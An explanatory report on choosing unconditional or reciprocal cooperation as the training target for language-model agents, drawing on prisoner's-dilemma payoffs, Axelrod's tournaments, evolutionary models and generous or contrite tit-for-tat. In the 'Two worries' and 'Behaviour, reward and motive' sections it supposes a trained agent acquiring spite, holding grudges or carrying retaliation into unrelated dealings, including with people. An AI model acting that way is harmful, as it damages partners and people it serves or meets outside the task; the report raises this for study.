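# Unconditional or Reciprocal Cooperation as the Training Target for Language-Model Agents

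## What does it mean to train an agent to cooperate unconditionally or reciprocally?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, like those behind chat assistants, chooses actions on somebody's behalf, such as placing orders, answering messages or negotiating terms. When two such agents deal with each other repeatedly, each can often gain at the other's expense, but both do badly if both try it. A developer who wants an agent to cooperate in these dealings can choose between two training targets, which are behaviours that training is meant to produce. An agent that cooperates unconditionally does so in every round, whatever the other side has done, while a reciprocal agent decides whether to cooperate based on how the other side has behaved so far.

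Suppose two manufacturers pool their orders for a scarce component to get a better price. Every month their purchasing agents, A and B, each state how many units their firm needs, and the supplier splits the delivery in proportion to the two figures. In February B states 900 units when its firm needs 600. B's firm ends the month with a surplus, A's firm runs short, and A can work out from the delivery records that B overstated its firm's need.

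If A cooperates unconditionally, it keeps stating its true need in March and afterwards, however often B pads its figure. If A is reciprocal, it does something in March that hurts B's firm, such as padding its own figure or leaving the pool for a month. Once B has gone back to honest figures, A's behavior in April depends on which reciprocal rule it follows. Under some rules A also goes straight back to honest figures, while under the harshest it never states an honest figure again.

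### The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

The usual model for dealings like these is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, where defecting means gaining at the other player's expense. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
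| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950, during the RAND Corporation's work on game theory. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Defecting yields 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 0. Defecting therefore yields more whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

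The payoffs also satisfy a further condition, that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Over two rounds, mutual cooperation earns each player 6, while taking turns earns each player 5 (one successful defection plus one exploited cooperation), or an average of 2.5 a round.

All of this concerns a single round. When the same two players meet repeatedly, one can respond to the other's defection in later rounds, which can change whether defecting is the better choice. But if both players know which round is the last, both have reason to defect in it, because no later round follows. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure cooperation in the last, so they have reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Modellers usually avoid this by leaving the end open. After each round, the game continues with a fixed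 probability δ, called the continuation probability. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play with the payoffs above. In one setting, the game had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.95 and the average game was 20 rounds long.

How large δ must be before a purely self-interested player prefers to cooperate depends on the partner. If the partner cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever, cooperating throughout earns 3 a round, or 3/(1−δ) in expectation. Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 a round afterwards, or 5 + δ/(1−δ), so cooperation does at least as well once δ reaches 1/2. If the partner only copies the player's last move, the player may be tempted to defect once for 5, take 0 in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then carry on as before. Cooperating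 in those two rounds is worth 3 + 3δ, so defecting once gains nothing when δ is 2/3 or more. A δ of 0.95 is well above both thresholds, so cooperation is the better course with either partner. If the partner cooperates regardless, no value of δ makes cooperation the better course.

### Six strategies, each written as four probabilities

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives, for any history of play, the probability of cooperating next. Six of them recur in this literature:

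- **Always-cooperate** and **always-defect** ignore the history.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.
- **Generous tit-for-tat** does the same, except that it answers a defection with cooperation some fixed share of the time.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever.
- **Win-stay lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, starts by cooperating, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

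After the opening move, each of the six strategies depends at most on the outcome of the previous round. There are four possible outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first), so an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, fully describe each strategy. The table sets the generous share at one third. Its last column shows each strategy's moves in rounds 1 to 5 against a partner that defects only in round 2, as agent B did with its February order.

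| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Rounds 1–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C C C C C |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C C D C C |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | C C, then D two times in three, then C C |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | C C D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C C D D D |

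Papers list a strategy's responses in different orders. Grim trigger is CDDD in *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014), which follows the order used here, and DDDC in *Phase diagram of Symmetric Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma of Two-Companies* (2011), which runs from DD to CC. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) adds the opening move as a fifth probability. The opening move can substantially change long-run payoffs. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one starts with a defection, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

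With both players' strategies written this way, multiplying their entries gives the probability of each outcome in the next round. Suppose A cooperated and B defected in the last round, which is CD from A's side and DC from B's. The chance that both cooperate in the next round is A's entry for CD times B's entry for DC. If A plays generous tit-for-tat and B plays tit-for-tat, that chance is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

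Four numbers may be too few to describe an agent that can read the entire record of past dealings. For long-run payoffs, a result by William Press and Freeman Dyson, which *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) takes as its starting point, partly answers this concern. Against any opponent, however long its memory, a player that looks back only one round earns in the long run exactly what it would earn against some opponent that also looks back one round. For language models, the four numbers work better as a summary of behavior than as a description of the mechanism. One counts how often the model cooperated after each outcome. Singh and colleagues gave their models the full history of the game and scored them in much this way, counting a defection as forgiven if the player cooperated in the very next round and as retaliated against if it defected.

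A low entry for CD means the agent retaliates, defecting after the other player defects. A grudge would appear as a low entry for DC, because the agent keeps defecting even though the other player has returned to cooperation. Neither entry is used while both players cooperate. When always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger play one another, every round is CC, so a developer cannot tell from a record of mutual cooperation, however long, which kind of cooperator it has trained.

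### Behaviour, reward and motive

Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift have identical rows in the last column of the table because both keep defecting, but grim trigger is still punishing the defection in round 2, while win-stay lose-shift is repeating a move that earns 5 a round. If the partner defected once more, win-stay lose-shift would go back to cooperating and grim trigger would not. The same moves can therefore come from different rules, and with trained agents it is even harder to infer what lies behind the observed behaviour. It helps to distinguish the behaviour the developer wants, the reward that training uses to get it, and the motive that the model may acquire.

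Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, show that an agent can reciprocate without having been rewarded for reciprocity. They wanted agents that start by cooperating, avoid exploitation and return to cooperation after a lapse, as tit-for-tat does, but in video-game-like worlds where no single action is labelled as defection. They trained a selfish policy with self-interested reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own payoff and treats the other agent as part of the environment. They trained a cooperative policy with summed-reward training, in which each agent maximises the total payoff of both. The reciprocity came from a rule they wrote for switching between the two policies. The agent keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the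 total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, and then goes back to cooperating.

In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, summed reward favours cooperation whatever the partner does. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. Summed reward therefore favours cooperating even with a partner that defects every time. If an agent is rewarded only for its own payoff, the behaviour that reward favours depends on the agent's training partner. When δ is 0.95, it favours steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner and steady defection against one that always cooperates.

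Motive is harder to identify. Here it means whatever the model's choices serve when circumstances change in ways that training did not cover, and it need not involve feelings. Suppose A pads its March figure in answer to B's padding in February. A may have learned that this makes B stop, or simply to copy B, or it may have acquired something like spite, which is valuing harm to another for its own sake, at least under some conditions. All three would look the same in March. They would lead to different behavior if the arrangement were about to end, so that punishing B could no longer change anything, or if A found an easy way to damage B's firm that had nothing to do with the orders. Lerer and Peysakhovich could read their switching rule to see why an agent defected. The developer of a language model that learned reciprocity from examples or rewards has no such rule to read, and has to infer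 the motive from how the model behaves in new situations.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The case for reciprocity as a target goes back largely to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first. Fourteen specialists submitted programs, and each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, came first with an average of 504 points a match. Two players who cooperated throughout a match would score 600 each. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect.

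*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports on the second tournament, in which entrants knew the results of the first but no longer knew how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to its being nice, quick to retaliate, ready to forgive and easy for the other side to understand, and that list guided much of the later work on cooperation.

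Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways of breaking out of a run of mutual defection, won about 31%. The field was friendly, with an average cooperation rate of 75%, and tit-for-tat did less well when the researchers added noise, meaning moves that go wrong by accident. In a much larger field of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that computers had optimised for the game, apparently in part because they exploited weaker players.

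Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format. They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the group winners to a final, repeating this for every possible split. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, an entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. They also point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent, so a ranking by matches won puts it last. This evidence suggests that starting with cooperation and being willing to answer a defection is sound advice across formats, but whether tit-for-tat is the best way to do this depends heavily on who else is playing.

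### Two worries

Those tournaments ranked fixed programs by points. A developer choosing a training target has to consider how the agent will behave after training, with partners not known in advance. Each target raises a different concern.

A partner can exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally, earning more than the agent by defecting against it, and nothing the agent does will make the partner stop. In the component pool, B's firm could pad its order every month for years. Other agents that learn from experience might learn to do the same.

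A model trained to reciprocate may retaliate over an honest mistake, or keep punishing B long after B has returned to reporting honest figures. It may also carry the habit of harming partners that harmed it into dealings unrelated to the pool, including dealings with people.

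## What does an agent that always cooperates lose, and who gains?

Suppose an agent that always cooperates and an agent that plays tit-for-tat each play ten rounds against a partner that always defects. The unconditional cooperator gets 0 in every round and the defector gets 5, so the match ends 0 to 50. Tit-for-tat also gets 0 in the first round, but it then defects and both players get 1 in each remaining round, so its match ends 9 to 14. Retaliating raises the agent's score by 9 points and lowers the defector's by 36. The case against unconditional cooperation therefore rests mostly on how much a partner can gain by defecting.

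The expected totals are the same in an open-ended game that continues after each round with probability δ = 0.9, because such a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds on average. The table gives the row player's expected total in each pairing.

| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
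| Always-defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

### The best reply to each kind of cooperator

An agent that always cooperates does so whatever its partner does, so each round is in effect a single prisoner's dilemma. The partner's best reply, meaning the strategy that earns it the most against this opponent, is to defect every time, and the gap between their payoffs grows as the game gets longer. The partner need not be hostile or clever to arrive at this strategy. If B's purchasing agent tries out different order figures and keeps whichever leave its firm best supplied, it will end up padding its order every month.

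Constant defection stops beating cooperation against tit-for-tat once δ reaches 1/2, as it does against grim trigger. The partner can also alternate, defecting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperating when it is about to defect. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²), compared with 3/(1 − δ) for steady cooperation. Cooperating does at least as well when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, the same threshold as for a single defection. Because tit-for-tat looks back only one move, no other strategy beats the best of these. Cooperating is therefore a best reply to tit-for-tat when δ is at least 2/3, which means the game lasts three or more rounds on average. At a δ of 0.6, alternating earns 7.8, cooperating 7.5 and constant defection 6.5, so a calculating partner would exploit tit-for-tat every other round. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996),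 a review of this literature for ecologists, gives the threshold for any payoffs as the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, describe always-cooperate as "submissive" because a player using it never earns more than its opponent. They reserve "partner" for strategies that aim to share the payoff of mutual cooperation but punish an opponent that does not cooperate. When δ is high and the benefit from cooperation is large enough, tit-for-tat, its generous version, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are all partners.

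### A defector among cooperators

The cases so far assume that the partner knows, or finds out, what kind of agent it faces. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption. Its models describe a large population in which players with fixed strategies meet at random. Strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because others copy them. Firms that copy the agent settings of their more profitable competitors would form such a population.

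Take one made up only of always-cooperators and tit-for-tat players, with δ at 0.9. Everybody cooperates with everybody and earns 30. Now one player switches to constant defection. If always-cooperators make up a share x of the population, the defector expects

50x + 14(1 − x) = 14 + 36x.

This exceeds 30 when x is greater than 16/36, or about 44%. The defector then does better than its neighbours and spreads, while at lower shares it does worse and dies out. For other continuation probabilities the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ), which rises towards one half as δ approaches 1. A defector can therefore do better than its neighbours whenever more than half of the population cooperates unconditionally, however long the relationships last.

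Always-cooperators lose the most, getting nothing from each defector they meet, while tit-for-tat players get 9. Tit-for-tat players lose too, because they now meet defectors that would have stayed away from a population of reciprocators. An agent that lets B's firm pad its orders may in this way also harm the firms B deals with next.

### Drift and cycles

The payoffs don't keep the share of always-cooperators below 44%. Until a defector arrives, always-cooperators score exactly what tit-for-tat scores, so the numbers of each type change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. In a population of fixed size N, the type of a single newcomer that does neither better nor worse than the rest has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. But always-cooperators only need to pass 44% for defectors to be able to spread. In a population of 100, the chance that a single always-cooperator's type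 drifts up to 45 players, just past that limit, is 1 in 45.

Always-defect cannot directly invade a population of tit-for-tat players, but it can after always-cooperate has drifted in. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. They show that any equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded this way, with a harmless strategy entering first and allowing in another that could not have entered by itself. Since this holds however sophisticated the strategies are, they argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how players explore new strategies than on their cognitive ability.

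The result builds on an older dispute. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued that reciprocity can resist invasion once it is fully established. This requires reciprocity to be evolutionarily stable, which means that once nearly everybody uses it, it outperforms every rare alternative. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) replied in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, has this stability.

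Brembs illustrates their argument with two newcomers to a tit-for-tat population. One is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The other is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies its partner after that. Tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-tat earn the same with each other, since neither defects first. When tit-for-tat meets suspicious tit-for-tat, it retaliates for the opening defection and the two then take turns exploiting each other, which earns tit-for-tat about 23.7 at a δ of 0.9. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection, has cooperation from the second round on, and earns 27. A small inflow of suspicious players is therefore enough for tit-for-two-tats to displace tit-for-tat. Forgiveness itself is an advantage here because suspicious tit-for-tat defects unprovoked only in the first round. If the suspicious players were constant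 defectors instead, tit-for-tat would earn more than tit-for-two-tats.

A population of defectors isn't stable either. Suspicious tit-for-tat behaves exactly like always-defect when the two meet, so it can spread among defectors by chance and make it easier for more cooperative strategies to follow, as Hilbe and colleagues point out. Tit-for-tat can also return without this intermediate step. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* gives a formula for the share of tit-for-tat players at which they start to earn more than the defectors around them. With the totals in the table above, that share is 1/17, or about 6%. Tit-for-tat players lose slightly to each defector but earn 30 whenever they meet one another, and in a small population chance alone can raise their share above that threshold.

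Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations restricted to always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Under some conditions it spent nearly all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though always-defect was the only strategy that did strictly better against itself than any other strategy did against it. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that Imhof and colleagues deducted a small amount from tit-for-tat's score for its complexity. This gives always-cooperate a real advantage while defectors are rare, so the cycle does not depend on drift alone. If the deduction were 0.1 points a match, always-cooperate would do better than tit-for-tat whenever defectors made up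 less than about 1.1% of the population, since tit-for-tat scores only 9 points more than always-cooperate against each defector.

García and Traulsen also object that two of the three strategies are cooperative, which biases the model towards cooperation. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation through reciprocity still evolved, but at a somewhat lower level. The direction of the cycle therefore seems better supported than any estimate of how much of the time a population cooperates.

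Accidental moves can help always-cooperate spread or keep it out. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* models a population of 100 in which always-cooperate easily takes over from tit-for-tat, because two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating for a long time after one slip, whereas unconditional cooperators never retaliate. But *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. Errors make rare histories happen, so two strategies that differ only in their response to a defection no longer score the same. Win-stay lose-shift, for example, can stop unconditional cooperators from accumulating because it goes on exploiting them after one accidental defection. Brembs counts this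 among its advantages over tit-for-tat.

Whether populations of AI agents would drift like this depends on how developers choose and update them. Unlike a biological population, a developer can hold a target fixed. But if the developer compares versions only in games without defectors, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat get the same score, so the scores give no reason to keep the retaliation. Language models do not seem to start out as unconditional cooperators. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) varied the payoffs in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, and Llama 3.3 chose always-cooperate only where cooperating did not lower its own payoff.

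### Free-riding on those who punish

The 44% calculation also supports the complaint that unconditional cooperation is unfair. Always-cooperators are safe from defectors only while enough of their neighbours retaliate, so they benefit from protection they do nothing to provide.

The problem is worse in groups. Suppose the component pool had ten member firms and one of them padded its orders. A firm that pays for an audit bears the whole cost, while all nine honest firms get fuller deliveries, so an honest firm that leaves the audit to another does better than the one that pays. Economists and biologists call this second-order free-riding, while the padding itself is first-order free-riding. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how, in the long run, cooperators who do not punish displace those who do, until too few punishers remain and ordinary free-riders can return.

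In the two-player game, by contrast, tit-for-tat gains by retaliating against a constant defector, scoring 9 points where an always-cooperator scores 0. The always-cooperator therefore benefits from tit-for-tat's deterrence only while it keeps defectors away, and has no advantage once they arrive. In the group game, punishers do worse than non-punishers precisely when there is someone to punish, so deterrence is harder to sustain.

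*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists reputation, voluntary participation, network structure and prior commitment among the proposed solutions. García and Traulsen describe a standard model of voluntary participation, in which players may stay out of the common project for a modest guaranteed payoff. With this option, the population can escape universal defection and then cycles between defection and cooperation backed by punishment. Punishers are the most common type in the long run. This model, too, has only a few strategies, and the result may not hold with a fuller set that includes players who punish cooperators.

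### Programs that read each other's code

Reciprocity in all these models needs repetition, since a player must see a defection before it can respond. Other work removes the repetition and lets each player read the other's program before a single prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses several such programs. Whatever they read, CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

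When FairBot meets FairBot, each one's move depends on a proof about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both cooperate. It applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If this had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this much from FairBot's program, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. A player that replaced its FairBot with a program that defects would meet defection in return and get 1 instead of 3.

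FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, since it can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) confirms this for a version of FairBot with a limited search, provided the limit is long enough to find that short proof. Barasz and colleagues regard cooperating with CooperateBot as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5 while CooperateBot earns 0. FairBot passes the second test because it can't find a sound proof that DefectBot cooperates and therefore defects against it, so FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other. The row program earns the following with this report's payoffs.

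| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot here, and it does better only against CooperateBot. That advantage depends on testing how the opponent acts against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this family bases its choice only on how its opponent acts toward it, and provably achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. The program therefore has to check how its opponent would act toward another program to tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one.

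The paper defends exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold can stay at home, or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into something worse but is very unlikely to. This can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to spread the cold in return. The paper argues that many things in the world "cooperate" only in the sense that they do not respond, and that an agent owes them nothing for it. This argument works well for viruses but is less persuasive when the unresponsive party is an agent acting for a firm or a person with interests of their own. The paper concedes in a footnote that enough concern for the other side would change the payoffs, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

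PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. Someone could write a program that punishes exactly those that exploit CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, and Barasz and colleagues show that such obstacles rule out many natural definitions of a best program. They call the setting artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code. García and Traulsen doubt that commercial agents will ever fully reveal their algorithms. Most agents will have to learn how a partner behaves by interacting with it, whereas PrudentBot works this out by proof from the partner's code.

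### When the loss is small

The 0 to 50 score is the result when an always-cooperator plays a whole match against a constant defector. How much the agent loses overall depends first on how often it meets one. If defectors make up a share d of its partners and the rest cooperate, always-cooperate averages 30 − 30d points and tit-for-tat averages 30 − 21d. At one defector in a hundred, the difference is 0.09 points on a total of nearly 30. A few mistaken retaliations could easily lower tit-for-tat's average by more than that.

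The share of defectors depends on the training target, however, because partners can look for agents that never retaliate. Suppose a partner defects in round 1, then cooperates in round 2 while it watches the response. From round 3 it defects if the agent did not retaliate and cooperates if it did. At a δ of 0.9, compared with cooperating throughout, this test lowers the partner's score by 0.7 points against tit-for-tat and raises it by 18.2 against always-cooperate, so it raises the partner's expected score whenever more than about 4% of agents cooperate unconditionally. The 44% limit applied to defectors that could not adjust, and reciprocators give unconditional cooperators almost no protection from partners that can. How often trained models and people run such tests is an empirical question.

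Brembs also describes work by Enquist and Leimar on free riders that leave as soon as a partner stops cooperating. Retaliation limits each victim's loss to roughly one round, but the free rider moves on to another victim. In their model, cooperation holds up only if partnerships last long enough and finding a new victim takes long enough. When the search is very quick, no length of partnership suffices. A variant of tit-for-tat that also refuses partners it has seen defecting on others reduces the number of these free riders without eliminating them.

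Unconditional cooperators can survive without retaliating if players stay put and deal only with their neighbours. Brembs reports simulations by Nowak and May in which players on a grid either always cooperated or always defected, and each square went to the most successful player in its neighbourhood. A lone cooperator died out, but a cluster of four could establish itself because each member had more cooperating neighbours than any defector had. A closed group of agents under one operator might resemble such a cluster, but an agent that takes orders from anyone on the internet would not.

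The discussion so far counts only the agent's own points. In the ten-round match with a constant defector, always-cooperate and its partner earn 50 points together, all of which go to the defector, so the agent's firm gets nothing. Tit-for-tat and its partner earn 23 together. A developer who cares about the combined total, as in summed-reward training, could still reasonably prefer the first result.

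Reciprocity can do better even on the combined total, because some partners would cooperate if defecting no longer benefited them. Such a partner exploits always-cooperate, for a total of 50, but cooperates with tit-for-tat, for a total of 60. If a share q of would-be exploiters respond this way and the others defect regardless, tit-for-tat produces an average total of 60q + 23(1 − q), which is more than 50 once q exceeds 73%. For a developer who values both sides' payoffs equally, the choice between the two targets depends largely on how many defectors would change their behaviour when an agent retaliates.

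## How should a reciprocal agent respond to defection and to mistakes?

Retaliation may change the behaviour of a partner that defected on purpose, but it gains nothing when the defection was an accident. In the component pool, a clerk at A's firm might mistype a stock level, leading A to order 900 units when the firm needs 600. B sees only an inflated order. If B retaliates, as tit-for-tat would, A now faces a defection and may retaliate in turn.

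### One accident between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | D (accident) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

The accidental defection starts the same alternation as a defection in the opening round, with an average payoff of 2.5 a round. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe tit-for-tat as error-correcting, but that is true only if the partner keeps cooperating while tit-for-tat retaliates, which another tit-for-tat player doesn't do.

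Only a further accident ends the alternation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated and both carry on cooperating. If the other player defects by mistake, both have defected, and they copy each other's defections until yet another accident brings the alternation back. So each accident takes the pair out of mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation, or out of alternation into one of the other two with equal chances. In the long run the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player then cooperates in 50% of rounds and earns

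¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This result is the same for any error rate above zero; the rate only determines how quickly the pair reaches it. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, a player cooperates in round n with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. At 1% errors, this falls to 75% by about round 34. If the game continues after each round with probability δ = 0.95, it lasts 20 rounds on average, and the two players still cooperate about 86% of the time. The damage is therefore worst in long relationships.

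Grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection, even an accidental one. If two players using it each err in 1% of rounds, the chance that at least one errs in a given round is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and then ends for good. Whether training can teach a model to retaliate permanently is a separate question.

### How generous can tit-for-tat be?

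Generous tit-for-tat breaks the alternation by sometimes answering a defection with cooperation. If it does so too often, partners start to profit from defecting. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) gave the limit as the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The payoffs used so far are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each number rules out one way of exploiting the agent. The generous share is denoted g.

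A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − g and, if so, loses R − S = 3. The single defection gives no net gain if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A partner that defects in every round gets an average of 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g per round, which is at most R = 3 if g is at most 1/2. Both conditions hold when g is at most 1/3.

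The formula assumes that the game never ends. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the retaliation may never come, and the first limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is about 0.26 when δ is 0.9 and falls to zero when δ is 2/3, the threshold below which even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter a single defection. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, an analysis of many computer tournaments, likewise recommends less generosity when the match may end at any time, and more when moves can go wrong.

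With a 1% error rate and g = 1/3, a player cooperates with probability 0.99 after its partner cooperates and about 0.337 after its partner defects. The long-run cooperation rate x satisfies x = 0.99x + 0.337(1 − x), so x is about 97%. Each player earns about 2.97 a round, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat.

Generous tit-for-tat does worse than strict tit-for-tat against a partner that always defects. It cooperates in about a third of rounds, getting 0 in those and 1 in the rest, for an average of about 0.67 a round. Strict tit-for-tat averages about 1. The defector averages about 2.33 against generous tit-for-tat and about 1 against strict tit-for-tat. Suppose an agent's partners either always defect or follow the same rule as the agent. In long relationships with 1% errors, strict tit-for-tat then has the higher average payoff only if more than about two thirds of partners are defectors.

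The limit of 1/3 is the most generous an agent can be without letting a partner profit from defecting, but it isn't necessarily the best amount. When both agents forgive only 1/10 of defections, they already cooperate about 92% of the time and earn 2.91, and an agent still gets 0.9 against a constant defector. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* calculates both the most generous rule that resists a lone defector and the rule with the largest advantage over that defector, in a model where events in one of a player's games can spill over into its others. Without spillover, the second rule is strict tit-for-tat. With more spillover or more neighbours, players must be less generous to resist a defector.

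Generous players may also need stricter ones at first. In Discover's account of Nowak and Sigmund's work, generous cooperators could not establish themselves without less forgiving players, which later disappeared.

### Repairing a mistake by rule

Generous tit-for-tat repairs a mistake by forgiving at random, while other rules use what the players know about the mistake. Contrite tit-for-tat, which Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod studied in 1995, distinguishes justified defections from unjustified ones. A knows that its accidental defection in round 2 was unjustified, so it cooperates in round 3 and doesn't answer B's retaliation. B sees A cooperate and returns to cooperation in round 4, which limits the damage to one retaliation.

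This works only if A knows that its own move went wrong and both players agree on what happened. Suppose instead that A orders correctly, but a faulty delivery record makes B think that A padded its order. B retaliates, believing it is justified. A sees this as an unprovoked defection and retaliates, which B also considers unprovoked. The two then alternate retaliations, as ordinary tit-for-tat players do.

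Win-stay lose-shift needs less information: only the player's own last move and what it earned. After A's accident, A has earned 5 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes in round 4. Cooperation also recovers after a misread move, but takes one round longer. The weakness is again the constant defector. Win-stay lose-shift alternates between cooperation and defection against it, averaging 0.5 while the defector averages 3, the same as the defector would have earned by cooperating.

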